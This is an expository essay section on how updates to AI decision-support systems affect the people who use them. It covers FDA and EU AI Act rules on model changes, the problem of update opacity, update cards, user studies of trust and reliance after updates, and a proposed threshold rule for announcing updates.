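A 2019 FDA discussion paper gives an example of which updates a manufacturer can release under an existing plan and which need a new submission. Software in an intensive care unit analyses patients' heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen levels, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms without missing more unstable patients. Suppose the plan requires the software to catch at least 90% of unstable episodes in a fixed test. The manufacturer could then release a new version that catches 91% instead of 90% and reduces false alarms from eight to six per day. If the new version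 could also predict instability 15 minutes in advance and the manufacturer wanted to advertise this, the manufacturer would need to make a new submission, because the original plan did not cover that use.

The permitted update could still disrupt the team. Of 1,000 unstable episodes, the old version catches 900 and the new one 910. In the worst case, the old version caught all 90 episodes that the new one misses, so nurses would lose a tenth of the correct alarms they used to get. The accuracy condition alone does not limit these negative flips, but a manufacturer could include a limit in its plan.

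In 2021, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published non-binding principles for good machine learning practice that include focusing on the performance of the human-AI team and not just the model. The FDA can ask for a study with users when it reviews a particular device or plan, but it has no general rule requiring manufacturers to retest the team after every update.

### The EU AI Act

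The EU AI Act of 2024 has a similar arrangement for high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. The provider must show that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, and again after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43, if a system continues to learn after its release, changes that the provider specified in advance do not count as substantial modifications.

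A company could therefore retrain a credit model every three months within limits it had documented from the start. Offering the same model to landlords for choosing tenants would change its intended purpose.

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. Organisations that use a high-risk system must also monitor it and assign its oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Article 15 requires providers to reduce, as far as possible, the feedback loops that arise when a system learns from data its own outputs have influenced.

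Most of these duties do not apply yet because amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit models, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are largely exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives providers a reason to avoid changing them.

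The Act does not explicitly require a test of the human-AI team after an update either. It defines performance as an AI system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. If that purpose is to help a person make better decisions, a provider could reasonably monitor the person's decisions too, but it could also argue that monitoring the accuracy of the system's output is enough. Neither the Act's high-risk rules nor the FDA's rules cover most people who use a chatbot or coding assistant at work, so their protection when a model changes depends mainly on the provider's terms and their employer's tests.

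## Telling users what changed

After an update, an AI may answer a familiar kind of case differently, and its users may have no way to tell whether the new answer is better. Hatherley calls this problem update opacity. He defines it as experts being unable to explain why the current version of a model gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input.

### Which answer to believe

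In Hatherley's example, a doctor enters a patient's details into a diagnostic system and acts on the diagnosis it gives. After an update, she sees a second patient whose symptoms and history match the first patient's in every relevant respect, and the system gives a different diagnosis. The same can happen if she moves between two hospitals that train their copies of the system separately, as hospitals do with version 2 of Epic's sepsis model.

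One possible rule is to believe the more reliable version. Hatherley discusses a philosophical theory of this kind, computational reliabilism, which holds that users are justified in accepting a reliable system's output. He objects that reliability depends on which cases one measures. A doctor may be more reliable than an AI across the whole population but less reliable for patients with a particular disease.

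The objection applies equally to two versions of a model. In the readmission example, the versions give different predictions for 70 of 1,000 patients, and the new one is right about 50 of them. A doctor who always believes the new version is right in 71% of these cases but wrong in every one that involves an elderly patient. Knowing where a model has changed can be more useful than knowing why. If the doctor knew that the new errors all involved elderly patients, she could settle all 70 cases correctly without understanding how either version works.

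Hatherley expects update opacity to do further harm. Users may accept the new answer because they are tired or assume that newer is better, and they may take longer to relearn the model. These effects are plausible, but he does not measure them. Users may also fail to notice that anything has changed, as participants often did in the experiment by Mohanty and colleagues.

### The comparison with human experts

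One objection is that Hatherley holds AI to a double standard. Colleagues change their advice without explaining why, and medical bodies often revise clinical guidelines for reasons that many doctors don't know.

Hatherley replies that unexplained changes cause trouble wherever they occur. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, frequent and unclear changes to the guidance on protective equipment left doctors confused and distrustful. He thinks the problem is worse with AI because a doctor can ask a colleague for her reasons but cannot question a model in the same way. Small updates can also change a model's answers drastically, one model can affect millions of decisions, and people tend to accept automated advice without checking it.

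This reply is more convincing for colleagues than for guidelines. A national guideline also affects many decisions, and most doctors cannot question the committee that wrote it. The important difference is that a doctor can compare the old and new texts of a guideline to see which recommendations have changed, which she cannot do with a model's weights.

A chatbot will readily explain why its advice has changed if asked, but the explanation may be only a plausible guess, because the new version normally has no record of how the old one reached its answer. Developers can limit drastic changes with compatibility training.

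Even if the objection succeeded, it would only give medical bodies a reason to explain their changes better too, without making update opacity harmless.

### Notices and trust

The simplest remedy is to announce that the AI has changed. Microsoft's *Guideline 18* advises developers to inform users of major model updates so they can adjust their expectations. Its example is a fitness tracker that at first counted steps poorly on hills and stairs and later improved. A user who learns this knows when to trust the tracker more. If the notice mentions only "an improved model", she has to find out for herself what changed by checking some answers she would normally accept. She may instead check less, because she expects the new version to be better.

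Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, tested how an update notice affects trust after an AI has made many mistakes. Of their 300 participants, half looked at shapes and half at animals. The images ranged from easy ones, such as circles and cats, to invented shapes and obscure animals. A simulated AI named each image, and participants said whether they thought it was right. They received no feedback.

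The AI was right 80% of the time in the first ten trials, 20% in the next ten and 80% in the last ten. Before the last ten, one group saw no message. The other groups saw a message in which the AI apologised, denied responsibility, promised to do better or reported that its model had been updated. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each set of ten.

When the AI became less accurate, average trust fell from 3.94 to 3.20 in the shapes task and from 4.42 to 3.72 in the animals task. Trust then rose above its starting level in the group that saw the update message. In both tasks, after adjustment for earlier trust, this group's trust was about 0.7 points higher than that of the group without a message. The denial was the least effective message.

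The AI was no more accurate at the end than at the start, so its performance did not justify the additional trust. Accuracy recovered by the same amount in every group, so the experiment cannot show whether the update message would have raised trust if accuracy had stayed at 20%. Pareek and colleagues compare the messages by their effect on trust ratings, not by whether they helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

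People looked for evidence of the AI's accuracy. The odds that they accepted its answer about an unfamiliar image were about 1.6 times as high if it had just identified a familiar one correctly. Relying on that evidence makes sense only if the AI is about equally accurate on both kinds of image.

Raising users' trust therefore doesn't necessarily improve how they rely on the AI. After the readmission update, the doctor should follow the AI more often on the patients it used to get wrong and less often on elderly patients. A message that only raises her trust may lead her to follow the AI more often, but it gives her no reason to follow it less often on elderly patients. Trust can also change without affecting behaviour, as it did when Wang and Yin changed an AI's explanations.

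### Release notes and update cards

Release notes typically list new features and improvements. The user has to work out how these affect her own cases, which she cannot do if the notes give only overall results or leave out what got worse. Hatherley suggests update cards, which would also describe changes in the training data, the model's biases and its error boundary.

The example below is for the readmission model. It assumes that the developer tested both versions on the same 1,000 patients, 100 of whom were 75 or older, and that the old version made 50 errors, all on patients under 40 with low blood pressure.

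| Readmission model: version 2 replaces version 1 | |
|---|---|
| Less reliable: check these recommendations | Patients aged 75 or over. Right for 80 of 100 (version 1: 100 of 100) |
| Type of new error | 12 patients rated low-risk who returned to hospital; 8 rated high-risk who stayed well |
| More reliable: routine checks no longer needed | Patients under 40 with low blood pressure. Right for 50 of 50 (version 1: 0 of 50) |
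| No change found | All other patients. Both versions right for 850 of 850 |
| Uncertainty | The error rate for patients aged 75 or over is probably between 13% and 29% |
| Reason for update | Retraining on recent admissions |

A much shorter note could say only that accuracy has risen from 95% to 98%. This is true, but a doctor who reads it might stop checking recommendations altogether. The next table shows how many decisions would be right per 1,000 patients.

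| What the doctor does | Checks | Right decisions, if her checks are always right | Right decisions, if her checks are right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses version 1 and checks its known errors | 50 | 1,000 | 992.5 |
| Uses version 2 with her old habits | 50 | 980 | 972.5 |
| Reads the short note and stops checking | 0 | 980 | 980 |
| Reads the card and checks everyone aged 75 or over | 100 | 1,000 | 985 |

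With the card, a doctor whose checks are always right catches all 20 new errors, but she has to check twice as many patients as before. If her checks are right 85% of the time, the card still helps more than the short note, but the team does worse than it did with version 1 because she makes 15 mistakes of her own while checking 100 patients to find 20 errors. If the developer could narrow the errors down to 25 elderly patients who take a particular drug, she would make about 996 right decisions. The usefulness of an update card therefore depends on how well the developer knows where the new errors are.

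Hatherley doubts that cards solve the problem, because developers often fail to revise their documentation and because a card describes a model's general characteristics without explaining why its reasoning about a particular patient has changed. The lack of patient-level explanation matters less if the card identifies the kinds of case that changed, since the doctor may need only that to decide when to check the model's output.

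Cards are harder to write for a general-purpose model. Mohanty and colleagues point out that thorough testing becomes impractical when people use models in ways the developer did not anticipate. For example, the provider of a language model cannot know how well a new version handles one company's invoices. The company would have to run its own invoices through the old and new versions and write the card itself.

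### Explaining why two versions differ

Explaining a single changed answer might help where a card is too general. Ordinary explanation tools cover only the current version. They might show, for example, that an applicant earning £30,000 would have got a loan if they had earned £45,000. Hatherley proposes research into "bi-factual" explanations, which compare two things that actually happened. They would show why the current version gave one patient a different diagnosis from the one the previous version gave a similar patient.

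For instance, a doctor might learn that the old readmission model gave most weight to earlier hospital stays and the new one gives most weight to a recent blood test. She then has to judge whether the blood test deserves that weight. If she knows that a temporary infection distorted the result, she can reject the new model's answer. Without such knowledge, the explanation may not help her choose between the versions.

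Explanations of complex models are usually approximations, so they can give a convincing reason that played little part in the model's answer. Hatherley cites research in which explanation tools produced reassuring results even for untrained models. Reading such an explanation takes a doctor time and may make them more likely to accept a new error.

Hatherley therefore suggests that simpler models, whose rules people can read, may often be the best choice for high-stakes decisions. If a readmission score adds two points for age and an update reduces this to one, the doctor can see the change. She still needs to know how the new score performed in testing to judge whether it is better. A simple model may also be less accurate, although Hatherley notes that researchers disagree about how often this happens.

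### Side-by-side demonstrations

Developers can also show users how the old and new versions handle the same case. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) found that the choice of case matters a great deal. In its experiment, 280 people recruited online helped to train an agent that moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. Some balls earned points and others deducted them.

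In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent play and corrected moves they disagreed with. The system then looked among a set of ready-made policies (rules for choosing moves) for the one that best matched their corrections, and offered it as an update. The researchers warned participants that an update could make the agent worse. They divided them into four groups:

- **Notice only (69 people).** They learned that the agent had changed and could not reject the update.
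- **Same board (62 people).** They saw both versions play on the board where they had made their corrections.
- **Random board (76 people).** They saw both versions play on a board chosen at random.
- **Contrasting board (73 people).** They saw both versions play on a board where the scores differed most.

Everyone except the notice-only group then chose which version to keep. An update could help on the corrected board but do harm on others, so the researchers also compared the versions' average scores across 18 boards.

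| | Same board | Contrasting board |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected updates that lowered the average score across 18 boards | 42.0% | 72.7% |
| Accepted updates that raised the score on the corrected board | 89.8% | 77.7% |

People who saw the same board kept 58% of the updates that made the agent worse overall. Solomon and colleagues attribute this to people's tendency to assume that feedback always helps. The demonstration may also have misled participants, because the system chose each update to fit corrections made on that board. In the notice-only group, 74% of updates raised the score on the corrected board, but only 65% raised the average across all boards.

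Participants were about equally satisfied with the same-board and contrasting-board demonstrations, so their ratings would not have shown which was more useful for judging updates overall.

At the end, participants could earn a bonus by playing one more game themselves or letting the agent play. In the contrasting-board group, those who let the agent play had better agents than those who played themselves. The other groups showed no such difference. The contrasting-board result is better evidence of good reliance than a trust rating, because it shows that people used the agent more when it was better.

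The results also suggest that people may go on trusting an AI after an update has made it worse. This evidence is indirect because the researchers measured trust only after all five rounds. The statistical tests seem to treat several choices by the same person as independent, which would make the results look more certain than they are. The participants were not experts, and the task was a simple game.

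In medicine, finding a contrasting case is harder. A developer can easily find patients on whom two versions disagree, but needs their outcomes to know which version was right. A striking example can also mislead. If the doctor sees one elderly patient whom the new model got badly wrong, she may stop trusting it on all elderly patients, although it is correct for 80% of them. The demonstration should therefore show how common such errors are.

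Some products let users switch between versions and compare them. Mohanty and colleagues ran a two-week diary study with ten active users of a website for identifying Civil War photographs, which offered both an old and a new face-recognition model. The users developed different folk theories about the models. Access to both versions therefore does not ensure that users agree on what changed or understand it correctly.

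### Practice with the new version

Users can also practise on past cases, making each decision with the new version's advice and then seeing the right answer. Players of the CAJA game learned an error boundary from this kind of feedback. In the readmission example, new errors affect only 2% of patients, so a doctor would see about 500 patients before she met ten such errors, but a set of 20 practice cases could include that many.

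A set like this exaggerates how often the model is wrong, so the doctor also needs to know the real error rate. Practice also takes time. If 200 doctors each spend half an hour on it, that adds up to 100 hours per update. It therefore makes most sense for rare updates that affect important cases.

### Deciding which updates to announce

All these remedies become less useful when updates are frequent. A doctor who uses ten AI tools, each updated monthly, would receive 120 update cards a year and would probably stop reading them, including the few that matter.

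Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, propose a rule for announcing only the updates that matter to users. The developer first chooses what to measure, such as accuracy, robustness or the quality of human oversight. After each update, it calculates how far the results have moved from those at the model's launch:

**announce the update if Δ(m₀, mᵢ) > ε**

Here m₀ is the list of results at launch, mᵢ is the list after update i, Δ measures the distance between them, and ε is the threshold. A simple choice for Δ is the sum of the absolute changes. The rule covers updates that stay within approved limits. Larger changes may require a new regulatory assessment or a rollback.

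Whether users are told about an update depends largely on what the developer measures. Suppose the threshold for announcing an update is a change of five percentage points. If the developer of the readmission model tracks only overall accuracy, the change is three points and the developer tells users nothing. If it tracks patients aged 75 or over separately from everyone else, accuracy falls by 20 points in the first group and rises by 5.6 in the second. The sizes of the two changes add up to 25.6 points, so the developer has to announce the update.

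Comparing each update with the launch version also causes two problems. If the developer later restores the original model, the distance returns to zero and the rule requires no announcement, even though doctors who have adapted to version 2 have to change their habits again. If the developer keeps version 2 and makes only tiny changes, the rule requires an announcement for each one because the model is still far from the original. Comparing each update with the last version that users were told about would avoid both problems.

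Ferrario and Hatherley also recommend giving different groups different amounts of detail. They imagine a system that helps doctors decide where to treat stroke patients. An update makes it slightly more accurate overall, but also makes it recommend transfer to a specialist centre more often for some elderly patients. Doctors would see a short banner on the screen where they make the decision: "Transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from previous behaviour." They could tap it for a summary. Managers would get a fuller report, and auditors would get the complete test records.

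Users would also acknowledge receiving the information, so that investigators could later establish what a doctor knew when she made a decision. Ferrario and Hatherley argue that decisions made after this acknowledgement rest on appropriate reliance. This claim is too strong, because acknowledging a message does not show that a busy doctor understood the change or will remember it with the next patient. They leave it to future research to test whether such messages improve decisions. If they do not, the acknowledgement could make it easier to blame a doctor for an error that the message did not help her avoid.
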